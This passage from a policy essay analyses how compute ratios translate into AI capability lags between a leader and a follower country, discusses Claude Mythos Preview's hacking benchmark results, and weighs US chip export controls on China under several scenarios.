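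The faster trend could affect Leader and Follower in two ways. If a tenfold increase in effective compute still adds ten points, effective compute must be growing 25-fold a year instead of fourfold. The gap then stays at ten points and the lag falls from 20 months to about nine. If effective compute still grows fourfold a year but each tenfold increase now adds 23 points, the gap grows to 23 points and the lag stays at 20 months.

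The evidence doesn't clearly favour either possibility. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the Chinese models that set national records in May and June 2024 were 3.0 and 3.5 points behind the best American model at the time. The ten Chinese records from July 2025 to July 2026 were 6.3 points behind on average. That looks more like the second possibility, but a rising compute ratio could also have widened the gap, and two models from 2024 are too few for a good comparison.

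### Claude Mythos Preview

The jump in hacking ability worried governments most. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

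Mythos Preview's advance was mainly in exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness in a program into a working attack. It's less clear that it was much better at finding them. Companies that used it reported far more flaws, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use, so they were searching harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

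The jump in Mythos Preview's scores probably owes more to errors compounding over many steps than to harsh scoring. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model continued the existing improvement on separate puzzles but made a significant advance on simulated attacks with many steps. A modest fall in the error rate per step would produce that pattern. Harsh scoring doesn't fully explain the jump, because one of the benchmarks on which the model improved most, ExploitBench, gives credit for each of 16 levels of access to the target program.

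It is hard to tell whether compute or method was responsible, because Epoch AI has no estimate of the model's training compute. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model fits the old trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, and that the real change was that developers could make models larger again. If he is right, compute was the main cause, and Follower would have to wait for its own larger model.

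But size can't be the whole explanation. An early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through its development, was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Versions of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so the improvement between that version and the one Anthropic released in April must have come from further training. That training also used compute, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much, or whether it included a new method. Most likely, size and further training both contributed, and the model's larger size made the later training more effective.

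Results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggest that a tenfold difference in compute doesn't fully explain the gap in hacking ability. K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so if every step were equally likely to fail, it would fail about 7% of steps. The best public models, with six or seven successes, would fail about 1.3%, a fivefold difference. If the failure rate fell with compute at the same exponent as loss, that difference would require a compute ratio in the tens of thousands. With the steeper exponent for task horizons, it would require a ratio of about 40. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but American companies probably also have better methods or more training aimed at such tasks.

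### Proofs and other all-or-nothing results

A single wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof, so a small deficit in reliability could matter most in mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems from leading American companies proved several famous conjectures. This doesn't establish that a developer with less compute could not have done the same.

The many-step calculation gives this some support. Suppose a proof takes 460 steps, with the error rates of 1% and 1.43% used above. One attempt succeeds about 1% of the time for Leader and 0.13% for Follower. Leader can make 100 attempts, and a computer can check each one, so its chance of finding a proof is 63%. Follower can make ten, so its chance is 1.3%. The gap in error rates is the same as before, but the compute ratio now affects both the quality of each attempt and the number of attempts.

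A year later, Follower has the compute that Leader had, and its chance is also 63%. The deficit is still a 12-month delay, unless being first is what matters. These proofs are at most a few months old, so we can't yet tell from them whether followers need longer than usual to catch up. If a Chinese model soon proved the same theorems, that would be weak evidence, because it could have learned from the published proofs. The fair test is how long a developer with less compute takes to settle an open problem of similar difficulty.

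Benchmarks are a less demanding measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute could repeat a result about seven months later without buying more chips. The rate is very uncertain, and K3's lag on FrontierMath suggests that it may not apply to research mathematics.

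### Which curve fits which observation

No single curve fits all of this evidence, and the different curves imply different things for a fixed compute ratio.

| Observation | What fits it best | Effect on the gap at a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores on a benchmark | An S-curve in log compute | Widens, then closes |
| A single skill in small models | A chance of learning it that rises with size | Follower usually gets the skill later, but sometimes first |
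| Success on long tasks | A smooth fall in errors that compounds over many steps | Widens, then closes, later for longer tasks |
| The arrival of reasoning models | A new method | Widens until Follower copies it |
| Mythos Preview's hacking | Compounding, with an unknown mixture of compute and method | Widens at least until Follower has similar training |

The case for sudden jumps lacks an example of an ability that always requires the same amount of compute. The MMLU threshold moved when developers trained on more and better text, and DeepSeek reproduced reasoning with a fraction of o1's compute. Word in Context shows that when two models use the same training recipe, one can succeed while another with an eighth of the compute only guesses, but recipes improve. Mythos Preview and the proofs may be exceptions. If a developer with a tenth of the compute still can't match them long after reaching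 the amount of compute their makers used, the smooth curves leave out something important.

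## What each view implies for export controls

An export control can change the compute ratio but not how capability depends on compute. Two officials might agree that a new rule will raise the ratio from 10 to 20 but disagree about whether that is worth the lost sales, because one expects diminishing returns from AI and the other expects AI to speed up its own development.

### The rules at the end of 2026

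The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse most applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Since January 2026 it has considered them case by case. BIS limits sales to half of American shipments and requires exporters to certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The government also takes a 25% cut, according to Loveless in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

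Far fewer of these chips have reached China than BIS has approved. Licences from December 2025 to May 2026 cover more than 879,000 chips, but the records list them as not shipped (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July a Commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

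The November 2026 rule deals with chips that never enter China. Exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already required a licence (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but those companies could still rent computing power in someone else's data centre. The rule is meant to stop them from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

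Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 H100s. At the 30% efficiency assumed at the start, 760 H100s would take 51 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and about ten months for one the size of Kimi K2.5's. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for small experiments, but not enough in one place to train a leading model quickly.

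Data centres that already supply more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses all foreign computing power. Those slower releases would add about three months to its average lag. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, cutting Moonshot's effective compute by a factor of 1.8 would add the same delay.

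### If the gap is constant

Changing the compute ratio from R₁ to R₂ changes the lag by

ln(R₂/R₁) / ln G years

For Leader and Follower, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 adds 3.6 months to the lag, and lowering it from 10 to 5 removes 3.6 months. Every doubling adds the same amount. A doubling would add 7.6 months if effective compute grew only threefold a year, and 2.1 months if it grew 50-fold. If Leader's government later lets the ratio fall back to 10, the lag returns to 12 months.

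The value of those 3.6 months depends on how Leader's advantage is measured. The table uses the same formulas as before to show how much larger that advantage is with a compute ratio of 20 instead of 10.

| Measure | Added in year 0 | Added in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Reducible loss | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Capability index | 3 points | 3 points |
| Task horizon | 6 minutes | 9.3 hours |

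If the index is the right measure, a government can estimate how many months of AI lead each rule preserves, expect that estimate to stay stable, and compare it with the revenue from selling chips. In keeping with this view, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose letting American companies sell chips to China as long as the US keeps about eight or nine times China's compute. They estimate the present ratio at 9 to 12, so a fall to 8 would shorten the US lead by between half a month and two months.

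John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants a slightly stricter limit. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes a plan to hold China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. Its *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* describes a later bill that would also limit each exported chip to 110% of the performance that China can produce at scale. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so the bill would bar its export if the 910C were the standard.

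The January rule is much looser than either proposal. Phillips-Robins and Tan think it could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would double the stock China had at the end of 2025. If they all arrived at once, they would halve the ratio and shorten the lag by 3.6 months. Actual sales have been much smaller. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would be 80,000 chips, which would shorten the lag by less than a week.

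Governments can't measure the ratio precisely, but moderate errors don't change the lag much. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite two estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025, one of 200,000 from the US government and one of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. If each chip had three quarters of an H100's computing power, the difference would equal nearly a quarter of China's stock, or about one month of lag. Uncertainty about smuggling corresponds to about three months of lag. But mistakes have lasting effects, because chips sold on the basis of a bad estimate keep working for years after the estimate is corrected.

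In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how two US policies would change the ratio of US compute to the total compute available to Chinese firms. Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the US ends H200 sales and curbs smuggling and remote access. The lags below assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that the two countries do not differ in any other way.

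| Policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | Lag at the 2030 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 | 5 | 8 months |
| Transactional | Grows fast | 7 | 3 | 6 months |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 | 17 | 15 months |
| Strict | Grows fast | 12 | 5 | 8 months |

By 2030, strict controls add about six months to the capability gap if Chinese production grows slowly and less than three months if it grows fast. Those gains are meaningful, but smaller than the compute ratios might suggest.

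### If the gap shrinks

With diminishing returns, each month of lag means a smaller difference in ability as time passes. Export controls would achieve less every year while costing just as much in lost sales, so a government should eventually relax them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is close to this view. Rhodium Group counts him among those who see self-improving AI as another step in AI's normal development and would rather keep China dependent on American chips.

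But the delay before Follower gets a given ability is still useful. Suppose Leader's AI learns to find certain software flaws in year 0, and Leader's engineers fix half of the remaining flaws every six months. Follower's AI learns to find them after 12 months, when 25% are left. With a ratio of 20, it takes 15.6 months, and 16% are left. If the engineers fix nothing, the higher ratio only postpones an attack that uses the flaws.

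Some defenders can fix security flaws very quickly. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Hospitals and power stations will probably take much longer to repair their systems. A government that expects the gap to shrink should therefore treat controls as temporary and use the extra time to improve defences.

### If the gap widens

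In 2022 the American government gave up its aim of staying one or two generations ahead in important technologies. Phillips-Robins and Tan recall that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said it would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them. The new aim makes more sense if a lead in compute keeps gaining value.

Anthropic makes that argument based on research feedback. It calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and wants the government to act quickly against smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.

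Gan's model of research feedback supports starting export controls early, but not if they will be brief. Without diffusion, Follower's capability depends on all the research it has done so far. A chip that Follower doesn't get in month 0 is missing for all 18 months that Leader needs to surpass every human scientist, while a chip it doesn't get in month 12 is missing for only six. But a six-month restriction that halves Follower's compute removes twice as much research at the end of that period as at the start, because Follower has four times as much compute by then.

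Delays in export controls have given Chinese developers time to buy hardware that was later banned. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), report that the Commerce Department recognised within a month that its October 2022 rules allowed the H800, but took until October 2023 to ban it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The H20, the alternative, had 6.7 times less computing power than an H100. For a developer with a fixed number of chips, that difference is worth about ten months. China also had five months to stockpile high-bandwidth memory between the first reports of a ban in July 2024 and the ban itself.

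The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be hard to achieve with chip controls alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a seven-month lag implies an effective compute ratio of 3.8, a 12-month lag needs a ratio of 10, and a 24-month lag needs 100. Rhodium Group's strict policy raises the chip ratio from 6 to at most 17, which would add about five months and bring the lag to 12 months.

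The rest would have to come from research feedback or from less copying. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the US lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and DeepSeek's researchers estimated a smaller effect. But if Chhabra is right, distillation matters more than any of the chip rules in Rhodium Group's scenarios.

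Gan's model also suggests giving priority to slowing diffusion, because secrecy does more than chip controls to keep Follower's models behind. At the leader's starting pace, raising the research compute ratio from 10 to 20 increases the resting gap from 0.08 to 0.09, while halving the diffusion rate increases it from 0.08 to 0.16.

Chip controls matter more for how many AI workers each side can run. If the ratio rises from 10 to 20, Follower can run half as many copies of its model, however good the model is. Lin and Heim make the related argument in RAND's commentary that efficiency gains help everyone, so total compute determines how far each side can scale up those gains. On this view, controls have to cover large quantities of older chips as well as the best ones, especially chips with fast memory, which suit inference. Lin and Heim wanted to ban the H20 for this reason. The January rule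 goes in the opposite direction on the H200, which has 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

### If a threshold decides the outcome

If the outcome depends on who first reaches some critical ability, only the ratio around that date matters. Suppose Leader's government can keep the ratio at 10, or allow a ratio of 5 for two years and then keep it at 20. Over four years, both policies have the same average ratio on a logarithmic scale. The first policy gives Leader a lead of 12 months, while the second gives it 8.4 months if it reaches the critical ability in year 1 and 15.6 months if it does so in year 3.

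The second policy risks getting the date wrong, and it is also hard to carry out because Leader can't take back chips it has sold. If Leader's stock doubles every year, even a complete ban on new chips for Follower takes two years to raise the ratio from 5 to 20. A government that expects a threshold within a few years therefore has to restrict chips well in advance.

The number of chips China can gather for a single project may also matter more than the national ratio. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the US would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but thought China could still put enough chips into one project to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. Harithas expected controls to become more effective later, because a leading model might need millions of chips by 2030, more than China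 could get by smuggling, importing weaker chips and making its own.

This argument works only if the critical ability keeps requiring the largest training runs of the day. The compute needed for a fixed ability falls every year, so an ability that takes a million chips in 2030 may take far fewer in 2032. Harithas also expects China to hide its progress, so the US might discover a major advance one or two years late. The leader could then lose a 12-month lead without knowing it.

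### Could controls backfire?

Critics have long argued that controls push China to make its own chips. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow fast and looser ones kept it slow, the compute ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, based on Rhodium Group's figures. Strict controls would still have given the US a higher ratio in 2027. Their disadvantage would come after 2030, when China would have a strong chip industry beyond the reach of American rules.

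The evidence that controls make such a large difference is weak. Anthropic points out that China's main programmes to build up its chip industry began years before the controls. It also cites an executive of a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the effort. China has limited H200 imports, and James reports that Chinese chips have taken over the domestic market. So China won't necessarily depend on American chips even if the US is willing to sell them. Controls have probably strengthened an effort that China would have made anyway.

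In a letter to the Commerce Department, Moolenaar accepts that selling chips can prolong Chinese reliance on American hardware (House Select Committee on China, 2025). But he argues that selling chips even moderately better than those China can make would hurt American AI and cloud companies. Limits on chipmaking equipment avoid this trade-off because they slow Chinese production directly. According to Lin and Heim, these limits are already making Huawei fall further behind.

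Another objection is that controls may not slow the discovery of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used in the original experiments for 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A quarter required almost no computation, partly because some were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

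The compute used in these experiments has grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A university would struggle to get that many, but they amount to only a two-thousandth of China's stock at the end of 2025. Barnett is probably right that export controls won't prevent China from making most individual discoveries.

But the study can't show how quickly a country makes discoveries, because it counts only published experiments and leaves out failed ones and many later tests at larger scale. Barnett acknowledges these omissions, and that the study also excludes proprietary models and later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Lin and Heim add that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field instead of companies with huge numbers of them. With a tenth of the chips, Chinese researchers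 could perhaps make any one of these discoveries, but not as many at once.

The objection to export controls that worries people most is that, if a decisive threshold seems close, a rule that raises the lag from 12 months to 15.6 might convince Follower's leaders that they have to sabotage Leader's project before it succeeds. Even without a threshold, China could retaliate economically. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the US from committing fully to strict controls.

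Anthropic replies that a close race is dangerous too, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without enough safety testing. It also thinks a large lead would give the US more influence over AI safety in China. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict controls argue that the US can risk slowing its own development only if China slows too.

There is little evidence about how Chinese leaders would react, so it is hard to say which danger is greater. Anthropic's reply is more convincing if Leader uses its lead to slow down than if it races further ahead, and Follower can't easily tell in advance which will happen. A public target for the ratio might alarm Follower less than a promise to seek the largest possible lead, because Follower would know how much compute to expect.

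### Policies that suit more than one view

Better defences are useful on every view, even if controls fail completely. They matter most if the gap shrinks or if a dangerous ability has a fixed threshold, because Follower then soon becomes about as dangerous as Leader.

Enforcement against smuggling and unlicensed renting is also useful under nearly every view. Even a government that wants to sell China more chips needs it, because a cap on legal sales has little effect if Chinese companies can get as many chips as they like in other ways. Rhodium Group considers enforcement necessary for either of its policies to make sense. If Chinese developers had 2 million H100-equivalents at home and rented another million abroad, losing the rented ones would add about two months to the lag.

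Blocking distillation could gain more time than that with less diplomatic harm, but blocking it may become harder. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. Chip controls may help limit distillation because, Anthropic argues, distillation itself requires a minimum amount of compute.

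Controls on chipmaking equipment are valuable if the contest is still undecided around 2030, when China's own production could determine the compute ratio. They are much less valuable if a threshold is reached in 2027.

The case for selling chips up to a fixed ratio depends heavily on the constant-gap view. If the gap shrinks, a cap of ten to one will eventually be stricter than necessary. If research feedback is strong or a threshold is near, selling enough chips to lower the ratio to eight to one shortens Leader's lead by months that it may not be able to regain. Seeking the largest possible lead makes sense only if a lead keeps gaining value or a threshold is close enough to justify the lost sales and the risk of conflict. Selling freely now and tightening later is the hardest policy to defend, because a government must know the date of the threshold about two years in advance.
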